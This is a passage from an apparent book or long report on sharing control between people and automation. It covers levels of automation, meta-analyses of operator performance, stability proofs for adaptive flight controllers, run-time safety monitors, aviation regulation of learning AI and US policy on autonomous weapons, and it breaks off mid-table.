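In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote a report on undersea teleoperators, machines that people control from a distance. It included a scale of ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table applies the later, standard version of the scale to a drone that is low on battery and has to land somewhere.

| Level | What the computer does |
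|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the operator finds a landing place and chooses it |
| 2 | Lists all the possible landing places |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Suggests one and lands there if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to object, then lands |
| 7 | Lands, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Lands, and informs the operator only if she asks |
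| 9 | Lands, and informs the operator only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator |

If the operator doesn't respond because she is looking elsewhere, a level 5 drone stays in the air and a level 6 drone lands. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) similarly distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose command the machine waits for, from a human "on the loop", who can stop a machine that acts by itself.

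The right to object is useful only if the operator has time to exercise it. Suppose the drone's message takes one second to arrive, the operator needs six seconds to decide, and her reply takes another second. If the drone allows her five seconds, she has no more control at level 6 than at level 7. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes the related complaint that readers learn little about who controls what from being told that a human is in, on or next to the loop.

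From level 7 up, the computer always makes the decision, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator learns about it. The scale therefore combines the operator's control with the information she receives. An operator who may have to take over needs that information even when she has no say in the decision.

### Why automation can make the remaining job harder

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

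Taking over usually requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice. Suppose a drone pilot used to make 20 landings a week by hand. Her new autopilot fails on one landing in 1,000, so she now lands by hand about once a year, in conditions the autopilot couldn't handle. If engineers make the autopilot ten times more reliable, that falls to about once in ten years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. The F-15B pilot who rated the damaged aircraft better on a later day had benefited from such practice.

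Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator cannot check each decision by making it herself. At best she can judge whether the result looks reasonable.

### Four functions instead of one scale

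The ten-step scale describes a single decision, but an operator also has to find out what is happening. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the operator's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer has to consider the work left to the operator as well as the work the machine takes over.

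When a drone inspects a power line, the operator can gather information by aiming the camera by hand, or the drone can follow the wires and photograph every insulator itself. She can study the pictures, or software can mark the insulators that look cracked. Either she or the software can then decide whether to go closer, send a repair crew or have the line switched off. Finally, either she or an autopilot can fly the drone to the next tower. A company might fully automate the photography and the flying but leave her to study the pictures and decide what to do. Another might have software find the cracks but require her to fly the drone.

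The four stages leave out learning, which Saridis had included in his definition. Learning matters here because the drone's software may improve with every inspection while the operator, who no longer examines most of the insulators, gets worse at recognising a crack.

*Designing automation for human use* (2000) recommends choosing the degree of automation by its effects on people. Its criteria are workload, complacency, loss of skill, and situation awareness (knowing the system's state and what it is likely to do next). According to *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013), designers in practice have usually fixed the type and level of automation in advance, and research has repeatedly found unexpected losses of efficiency and safety.

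### Eighteen experiments and a trade-off

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, looks back on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which had tested at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage or also covered a later stage. Software that recommends sending a repair crew therefore ranks above software that only marks a crack.

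Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. An experiment in which people do a task by hand, with partial automation and with full automation has three pairs of conditions to compare. A pair scores +1 if performance was significantly better in the more automated condition and −1 if it was significantly worse. The average of these scores is a correlation called Kendall's tau. Three scores of +1 give a tau of 1, while two of +1 and one of −1 give (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Conditions that do not differ significantly count as tied, and tau is corrected for ties. The meta-analysis then averaged the correlations over all the experiments that had measured the same thing.

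| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked, but worsened it when people suddenly had to do the task by hand. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that more automation made it worse, three found no effect and one found an improvement. The average results for workload and awareness were of borderline statistical significance.

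The trade-off was steepest when automation chose the action instead of only helping people understand the situation. Across the six experiments that made this comparison, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One explanation is that people who choose each action themselves keep track of what is going on. But the −0.90 is uncertain because, judging by the values for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both.

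*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result for pilots. The computer located and identified a target, while the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Keeping people involved may not reduce their workload, though. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, 28 people directed robots through a brain interface. Full automation significantly reduced their workload compared with manual control, but sharing control with the robot did not.

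A company choosing between designs needs to know how much they differ in performance, as well as how they rank. Suppose that with software that marks cracks, inspecting a tower takes 10 minutes normally and 40 when the software fails. With software that also decides what to do, it takes 6 minutes normally and 180 after a failure, because the operator first has to work out what the drone has been doing. If p is the probability of a failure, the average times are 10 + 30p and 6 + 174p, so the more automated design is faster on average if p is below 1 in 36. The meta-analysis can't be used to calculate this threshold, because it gives an extra delay of one second the same rank as one of ten minutes.

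Better displays might reduce the trade-off. Slides hosted by NASA recommend transparency, which lets the operator see what the automation is doing, because it supports her awareness. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis team looked for an effect of display design and found none. It had too few experiments to rule one out.

### One operator and several drones

Much of the economic case for unmanned vehicles depends on one person supervising several. According to *GURU* (2026), American rules for small civil drones require a pilot to have a waiver to fly more than one aircraft at a time. The US defence research agency DARPA has demonstrated an alternative, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. The commander sets the mission and deals with exceptions, while the aircraft coordinate their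 own movements.

If a drone needs 20 seconds of attention and can then fly safely for 100 seconds, one operator can supervise at most (20 + 100)/20 = 6 drones. If better automation extends the 100 seconds to 200, the limit rises to 11. The real number is lower, because two drones may need the operator at the same moment and she needs time to remember what each was doing. *FleetScape* (2026) describes transfers of control as among the most demanding events for a supervisor. She may respond too late because she has lost track, or she may be mistaken about which mode the vehicle is in. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to each remote staff member, each car can get an average of 84 seconds of a person's time per hour.

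Two of the 18 experiments studied the supervision of unmanned aircraft. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes who took part. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) recruited active-duty military personnel to schedule the work of several drones in futuristic scenarios on a laboratory simulator. The degree of automation made no significant difference to their routine performance or situation awareness. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) gave military personnel without expertise in the task a drone-routing problem in a commercial simulator. Routine performance was worse with more automation (a correlation of −0.82), the only negative result among the 16 experiments that measured it. Situation awareness did not change.

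Automation may still help someone who supervises several drones. An experiment that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, and a poorly designed aid can make a task harder. Drones are the vehicles to which one would most like to apply the trade-off, but the meta-analysis shows no benefit from automation in these two experiments, and neither contributed a measure of performance after a failure.

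### Students and experts

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to complex work. Only 4 of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and those 4 gave little support to the predictions. One, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any measure. Another, with airline pilots, found the expected gain in routine performance but did not measure what happened when pilots had to return to manual control.

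Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures with the help of software that provided different levels of automation. Crews with more automation handled failures no worse than those with less, and by one measure they were more aware of the situation.

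Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, but in the simulator a valve in the plant stuck while the software that helped the crews kept working. In the power line example, this is like testing whether an inspector can deal with a broken insulator that her software has correctly marked, rather than whether she would notice one it had missed. They also pointed out that the study had no measure of routine performance, that eight crews in each condition may have been too few, and that the operators' own ratings did show the expected trend. The objection about the valve seems decisive against the claim that the study refuted the effect. However, evidence from experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real work.

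### What a single number leaves out

Armed forces and manufacturers often describe a whole vehicle by one level of autonomy. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended ending this practice. The Board thought it more useful to state which functions the computer performs and which people perform, since this can change between mission phases and between team members.

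Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) included the idea of levels of autonomy among *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions: how well a machine can look after itself and how free it is from outside control. No single scale can rank a drone that can land perfectly but must wait for permission against a crude one that does not respond to its operator, because the first is more capable and the second is freer from control.

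The problem gets worse with several vehicles. In *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024) grade a team on five functions: dividing a mission into tasks, matching tasks to vehicles' abilities, allocating them, ordering them and reallocating them when something changes. Each function gets a 1 if a human is in the loop, a 2 if on the loop and a 3 if out of the loop. In their example, the grades are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 2. The average is 2, or "on the loop", although only reallocation has that grade.

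Control can also shift within seconds. In each encounter, Tabassum and Bai's collision-avoidance software decides whether to wait for the remote pilot. If the pilot's command arrives late, the software adapts it to the new situation, and in 84 per cent of cases it could still carry out the kind of manoeuvre the pilot wanted. The drone therefore has no fixed level of autonomy during an encounter. The simulations involved no human pilots, so they do not show whether a pilot would understand which commands the drone had altered.

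Some people who tried levels of automation have abandoned them. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had ranked their cockpit automation in a rigid hierarchy. Several airlines found that no hierarchy fitted the many ways pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features, so they changed their rules to let pilots choose. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

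### The driving levels and who is responsible

In the same exchange, David Kaber, an engineer who defends levels of automation, pointed to their adoption by the standards body SAE International. Its six levels, which divide the work between driver and system, now dominate discussion of automated cars. The operational design domain, which appears in the table from level 3, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

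| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly, if at all | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and correct the system at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and reaches a safe state by itself | Nothing within the domain |
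| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes the human's role as ranging from "hands-on" to "mind-off". The level number does not measure quality. A level 4 shuttle may work on only one street at 20 kilometres an hour, while a level 2 car can go almost anywhere with its driver. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the classification leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how a car moves.

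The best argument for the SAE levels is that they help to assign responsibility. After a crash, an investigator, an insurer or a court wants to know who was supposed to be watching the road. At level 2 it was the driver, and at level 3 it was the system, unless it had asked the driver to take over in time. A detailed profile of functions would give a designer more information but make this question harder to answer. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends levels as a design aid, and argues that one can simplify or extend the scheme to suit the purpose.

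The levels of driving automation are more useful for defining what a person must do than for predicting whether she can or will do it. Level 2 requires constant attention from someone who has little to do, a problem Bainbridge had warned about, and the safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018 was not watching the road. Level 3 lets the driver look away but requires her to understand the traffic soon after a request to take over.

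### New experiments, and what laboratories miss

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support part of the trade-off. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students do a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged whether the aircraft would come too close to each other. For the other half, the software resolved the conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups.

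Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many. Those with the less automated version raised more false alarms. A 12-second delay might be harmless for a vehicle with minutes to spare, but it would be too long for a car in city traffic.

Griffiths and colleagues also tried to predict when a supervisor would respond badly, but did not replicate their earlier result. In their previous study, people whose trust in the automation had risen were slower to respond to its failures. In the new one, rising trust was associated with resolving more of the conflicts the automation missed. Designers of a system that handed work back to the operator according to her trust in it would therefore choose opposite rules depending on which study they followed.

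Research on drivers is also inconsistent. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated their own awareness. But *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of partly automated driving found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others did not.

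The larger gap concerns long, uneventful supervision. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to monitor a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its changes were correct. They reacted more slowly the longer they had waited since the previous change. The longest wait was 92 seconds, whereas the automation in the air traffic experiment failed on average once every 15 minutes.

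Someone who supervises a mature system may go months without needing to intervene. If she needs to intervene once in 1,000 hours, a researcher who wants to observe 30 such moments under realistic conditions needs 30,000 hours of supervision, or about 15 years of full-time work by one person. Making failures more frequent shortens the experiment, but participants then learn to expect them. Companies with large fleets accumulate 30,000 hours quickly, so researchers could use their records to study how supervisors respond after a long quiet period, provided the records include when the person noticed the problem as well as when the vehicle stopped.

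## Proving that a learned controller is safe, from 2009

The F-15B flights left open how to certify a controller that changes itself, but NASA already had a project on that problem. Emami and colleagues date the project to 2009, but its plan, NASA's *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control*, is from April 2007. The plan lists at least eight accidents to transport aircraft between 1977 and 2005 that followed serious damage to the airframe or control surfaces and killed 1,114 people in total. According to the plan, adaptive software is hard to certify because it modifies itself, so it does not fit the established process for showing that an aircraft's controls are stable.

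The project began to focus on simplicity in 2009, after a call for ideas in April and a workshop in Chicago in August. Its engineers counted three things as complexity: mathematical operations that need special care, such as division by a number that could be zero; constants that somebody has to tune; and inputs and outputs, each of which can fail. The 23 thresholds in the first F-15B network were tunable constants. Bomben and colleagues listed other barriers to using adaptive control in production aircraft, including engineers' limited knowledge of how such controllers fail.

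### What a stability proof establishes

Engineers usually prove that an adaptive controller is stable by a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They choose a quantity V that is zero when the system is in the desired state and positive otherwise, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. Then they show that V can only fall, which they can do without calculating the motion itself.

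Take an aircraft that rolls. When it is healthy, the air damps the roll, and its roll rate p_m, in degrees per second, follows

p_m' = −2p_m + r

where r is the pilot's command. Damage leaves only a quarter of the damping, so the real roll rate p follows p' = −0.5p + u. The controller applies

u = r − kp

where k is the damping it adds. The correct value of k is 1.5, but the controller starts at 0 and has to find it. Let e = p − p_m be the error and w = 1.5 − k the damping that is still missing. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

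e' = −2e + wp

The learning rule is k' = Gep, where G is the learning rate. If the aircraft is rolling right and too fast, e and p are both positive and k rises. Now choose V = e² + w²/G. Its rate of change is

V' = 2e(−2e + wp) − 2wep = −4e²

Engineers choose the learning rule so that the terms containing w cancel, and V therefore never rises. If the error is zero when the damage happens, V starts at 1.5²/G. Because e² is part of V, the error can never exceed 1.5/√G, which is 15 degrees per second when G = 0.01.

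This result applies to the learning rule itself and holds for every value k takes as it changes, so nobody has to check each version of the controller that the rule might produce. It does not guarantee that k reaches 1.5, because in straight flight p is zero and k stops changing, even if its value is wrong.

In the proof, a higher learning rate G lowers the limit on the error, which is 1.5 degrees per second at G = 1. But the proof assumes that commands take effect at once. At a steady roll of 20 degrees per second, small errors start to grow with a delay of about 0.4 seconds if G = 0.01, and with a delay of about 0.005 seconds if G = 1. The signal delay on the F-15B was about ten times the delay needed at G = 1, so an engineer who chose that value from the proof alone would make the real aircraft oscillate.

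The proof leaves out several things, including delay. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues state the conditions for the project's own controllers. Emami and colleagues discuss similar conditions for neural networks in general.

| What the proof assumes | In the roll example | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
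| The adjustable gains can cancel the whole fault | Damage changes only the roll damping | Damage that also makes the nose pitch during a roll |
| Commands have their expected effect | One unit of u gives one unit of roll acceleration | A control surface at its limit |
| The controller measures every state | It knows p exactly | A faulty gyroscope |
| The fault is constant or changes slowly | The correct k stays at 1.5 | A panel that flaps |
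| The unknown part depends only on the aircraft's motion | Nothing else rolls the aircraft | A stuck aileron, or another aircraft's wake |

### How one steady push defeats the proof

Suppose the damage also bends a panel that pushes the aircraft to the left with a constant 4 degrees per second squared. The error now follows e' = −2e + wp − 4, and

V' = −4e² − 8e

At e = −1 this is +4, so V is rising and the proof no longer holds. The learning rule can adjust only one number, and adjusting it to reduce the error cancels the push. If the pilot holds a roll to the right at 2.5 degrees per second, the push cancels when 2.5w = 4, which means w = 1.6 and k = −0.1. The error is then zero, but the controller has removed all the damping it was supposed to add. In a roll slower than 2 degrees per second, the same rule drives k towards values at which the aircraft has negative damping and speeds up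 its own roll.

The usual repair is to let k shrink towards zero unless new errors keep it up, as the weights did in the redesigned F-15B network. With G = 1, let the rule be k' = ep − 2k. If the push is never stronger than 4 in either direction, then

V' ≤ −4e² + 8|e| − 4w² + 6|w|

This is negative whenever |e| is greater than 2.25 or |w| is greater than 2. V may rise within those limits but has to fall outside them, so e and w stay bounded.

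Engineers can therefore recover a proof, but only of a weaker property, boundedness, which means that the values do not grow to infinity. A pilot needs more than that, because the region in which V may rise includes w = 2, where k = −0.5 and the aircraft has no roll damping.

### Three simple controllers on an F-18

NASA compared three adaptive controllers with an ordinary one on a modified F-18 fighter, in flights that ended in January 2011. The basic adaptive version had in effect one adjustable gain for pitch and one for roll, and a learning rule much like k' = Gep. The damped version learned more slowly during large manoeuvres and restrained the growth of its gains. The full version also had a term in each axis for outside disturbances.

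The engineers added the damping because of problems they saw in the simulator. The basic version coped very well with faults that its gains could cancel. With other faults, or when the pilot moved the stick fast, some error always remained, and the gains kept growing until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could and the aircraft became unstable.

Hanson and colleagues required the controllers to do no harm to a healthy aircraft. The basic and damped versions met this requirement, but the full version did not. Its disturbance term changed as the pilot moved the stick, so the aircraft responded unpredictably in pitch. The pilot rated this version 5 on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale for bringing the nose onto a target.

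Next, they simulated the loss of 80 per cent of the damping in pitch. All three adaptive versions made it easier to bring the nose onto a target, and their complexity made hardly any difference. With the damped version, Pilot A's tracking error was about as small as on the healthy aircraft with the ordinary controller. But he rated the healthy aircraft 2 and the damaged one 5, because he could feel the damaged one wander in a figure of eight. V is built from the tracking error, so even a perfect proof about V would not have predicted his rating.

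The hardest test reduced the roll damping by 117 per cent, which made it negative. The pilots flew in formation close behind another aircraft, and the full version generally did as well as the others or better. With the damped version, Pilot A flew into the vortex from the leading aircraft's wingtip, which pushed his aircraft steadily to one side. The gain started at the right value, but as he rolled against the push, it fell to zero, which brought the fault back. About two seconds later the gain began to grow in the opposite direction until it was doubling the fault, and a severe pilot-induced oscillation followed. The bent panel in the example does the same thing.

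Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering steady signals out of what the roll controller learns from, as they had already done for pitch. That would probably fix this fault, but it adds another filter to tune and verify.

In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues tested the same controllers on faults that mix pitch and roll, including a jammed stabilator. Added complexity generally improved the ratings for these faults. The basic version had the fewest side effects in flight, but the full version was usually the best with a damaged aircraft, so the flights did not confirm that simpler is better. Schaefer and colleagues noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not yet certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft.

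Many newer controllers have no proof of safety. A neural network that replaces the whole control law and uses no model of the vehicle can perform well even in strong disturbances, but Emami and colleagues report that its stability has often lacked a solid mathematical basis.

### Why miles of testing are not enough

One could try to show that a vehicle is safe without a proof, by running it until its record is long enough. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 how long that would take for driverless cars. The United States had 32,719 road deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

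If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. To be 95 per cent confident that a clean record did not come from such a car, one needs a distance over which it would have only a 5 per cent chance of staying clean:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Smith (2018) quoted this passage in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* to a mailing list of safety engineers a few days after the fatal crash in Tempe.

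The test is also difficult for safe cars to pass. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a given margin takes even more driving. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles. The same paper argues that the bell-shaped distribution used by RAND and two companies is inaccurate when crashes are few, and it proposes a method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes. This objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which follows from the exact probability of no deaths.

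Injuries are a quicker test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough for the same confidence. But few injuries at low speed may be weak evidence about rare high-speed crashes, which cause many of the deaths.

All these figures assume that the car does not change during the test. An engineer who changes the software at mile 200 million has to argue that the earlier miles still count. With a controller that learns as it drives, this problem arises constantly. The managers of Deep Space 1 had faced a small version of it when they refused to send an untested patch.

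### A verified monitor around an unverified controller

Engineers can avoid having to prove that a learned controller is safe by pairing it with a simpler backup. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a monitor checks the vehicle many times a second, and a switch hands control to the backup just before the vehicle could leave a safe region. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

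Suppose a learned controller flies a drone towards a fence at 10 metres a second. The backup can do one thing, which is to brake at 4 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 100/8 = 12.5 metres

If the monitor switched at 12.5 metres, the drone would hit the fence. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the rotors take 0.3 seconds to begin braking, so the drone may fly for another 0.4 seconds first. The monitor also has to assume the worst about the learned controller, which might spend those 0.4 seconds accelerating at 4 metres per second squared. The drone would then cover 4.3 metres and reach 11.6 metres a second, and its braking distance would grow to 16.8 metres. With one more metre for errors in the measured position, the switching point is

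4.3 + 16.8 + 1 = 22.1 metres from the fence

At 30 metres from the fence, the monitor lets the learned controller's commands through, but at 22 metres it blocks them and the drone brakes. If the learned controller was not in fact accelerating, the drone stops about 6.5 metres short of the fence. A drone that needs to inspect the fence more closely has to approach more slowly. At 5 metres a second, the switching point is 8.8 metres. Once the drone has stopped, the monitor can return control to the learned controller and continue checking.

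None of these numbers depends on how the learned controller works. The drone would still stop before the fence even if the controller were a neural network with millions of weights that changed in flight. Tabassum and Bai's software relies on a similar calculation, with a remote pilot in place of the learned controller.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighters such as the F-16 applies the principle to terrain, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system compares the predicted flight path with a map of the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has almost no time left to avoid a crash. The US Air Force has also flown learned agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Because those pilots were part of the backup, the flights are weak evidence that an unmanned aircraft could rely on software alone.

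NASA had protected the F-18 in a similar way. The crew could fall back on what NASA called a "robust reversionary configuration". NASA also flew the tests at about 25,000 feet and 240 knots, where no combination of control-surface movements could overload the structure and the aircraft had enough height to recover.

Run-time assurance needs a safe action and a way to recognise danger in time. A drone that can hover can brake and wait, but an aeroplane cannot, and for a car on a motorway, braking may itself cause a crash. The backup also depends on a model of the vehicle. If one of the drone's motors fails and it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 39 metres to stop instead of 22. A monitor designed for the undamaged drone would still switch to the backup 22.1 metres from the fence, and in the worst case the drone would hit the fence at 8 metres a second.

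Engineers most wanted controllers that learn for handling damage, which is also when a fixed monitor is most likely to be wrong. The monitor could estimate the braking power in flight, but then it would be adapting too, and somebody would have to prove that the estimate is safe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, lists run-time assurance as one way to reduce risk but still calls for new standards and certification processes written for AI.

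### How aviation authorities treat learning

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, meaning a frozen controller, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation.

For frozen controllers, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely without prescribing how. The detailed guidance for software is harder to apply to a neural network, because it relies on tracing each part of a design back to a requirement. An engineer can explain that the parcel drone's hovering thrust is 20 newtons because the drone weighs 20 newtons, but nobody can say which requirement the 4,000th weight of a neural network fulfils. The FAA suggests extensive stress tests of the network by itself, followed by tests of the system and of the whole aircraft.

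A company may train an improved version of a controller on data collected in service, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. According to the FAA, the latest standards for collision-avoidance equipment, known as ACAS X, already use risk models that engineers developed with machine learning.

Nobody can approve each version of a learning AI, because new versions appear during operation. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning itself, which it treats as a research topic. It says new regulations might require active monitoring and recurrent certification. A Lyapunov proof has the right form because it covers every value the learning rule can produce, but the F-18 flights show that its assumptions fail easily.

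The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with detailed rules. It proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards.

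Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in service, because an engineer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it. Emami and colleagues describe flight controllers developed this way. In a summary of its approach for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) asks for configuration control, which means knowing exactly which version is in use. It also asks for monitoring after deployment to detect falling performance and operating data that drift from the training data. The summary has no separate category for controllers that learn in service.

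The FAA has thus named the category but postponed dealing with it, while EASA's summary sets out general controls that would be hard to satisfy with a self-changing controller. For a manufacturer who wants approval soon, both positions favour freezing the controller. Even frozen systems are starting with modest jobs. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to be for runway-overrun alerts and then for the detection of other aircraft, neither of which involves flying the aeroplane.

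### Whether the machine should learn in service

If authorities approve only frozen controllers, the machine cannot perform learning, one of Saridis's three functions, while it is in service, and engineers do the learning instead. Suppose a drone inspects a bridge every week and has trouble with the wind around one pier. If retraining and approval take three months, the drone makes about 13 visits before it handles that wind any better, whereas a human pilot would have changed her approach after two or three.

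A controller trained in a simulator arguably met Saridis's wording once, during that training, although Wilson and colleagues would not call it intelligent control. The operator it replaces never stopped learning, so the replacement is at least incomplete.

Freezing the controller keeps test evidence applicable, because the controller in service is the one engineers tested. If 1,000 drones each learn from their own flights, they become 1,000 different controllers, and an accident involving one reveals little about the rest. An investigator would also need to know what the drone had learned by the time it crashed. According to the FAA, responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer as automation takes over tasks. It is hard to hold a designer responsible for a controller that kept changing after delivery.

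Learning can also make a controller worse. The FAA warns that a system may learn something inaccurate or something true only in unusual conditions. A few seconds in a wingtip vortex were enough to cause this problem on the F-18.

However, a frozen controller becomes out of date when the aircraft or its surroundings change, and nobody can train it in advance for every kind of damage. NASA cites the 1,114 deaths to argue for adaptation, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the figure counts everyone killed in those accidents and does not show how many of the aircraft any controller could have saved.

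Another argument for learning controllers is that pilots also keep learning after they qualify, and authorities handle this by retesting them at intervals. The FAA's idea of recurrent certification would extend that practice to machines. It would work less well at first, because examiners have long experience of how pilots go wrong, while engineers, as Bomben and colleagues pointed out, have little experience with adaptive controllers. A check every six months would also miss a gain that changes sign within seconds.

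The objections to learning in service are much stronger for some controllers than for others. If the software in the drone that adjusts to a parcel can vary the hovering thrust only between 20 and 30 newtons, and the gain only between 5 and 7.5, engineers can test the extremes, look for problems between them and prove stability for the whole range. A network that can alter any of its weights without limit has no such fixed range to test. A ban on both would be too broad, and it would be better to regulate controllers by how far they can change than by whether they change.

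Unmanned vehicles are the natural place to try this. The FAA recommends gaining experience where the risk is low, and it calls small drones ideal for that. A drone that learns incorrectly over an empty river will probably destroy only itself. The inspection drone could be allowed to learn how the wind behaves around the third pier while a verified monitor keeps it away from the road, provided the monitor's designer has accounted for a failed motor.

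## Human control over armed unmanned vehicles, from 2012

Saridis justified replacing an operator when she cannot be present or when her presence is not worth the cost. Both reasons presuppose that a machine may do her job if it is able to. Many people reject this when the job includes deciding to kill someone. They want a person to make that decision even if software could recognise and hit the target just as reliably, so no test result would change their minds. Others think test results should decide the matter. This disagreement has made the use of force the most disputed limit on intelligent control.

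An armed drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of a remotely controlled drone may make every decision about targets. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks based on sensor data and a stored description of its targets. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

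### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive that January and kept this requirement.

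The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone sent to destroy three tanks its operator has seen is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that attacks any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group. It remains autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

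Semi-autonomous weapons need no special permission. Most autonomous ones need the approval of three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The two texts differ in some details:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
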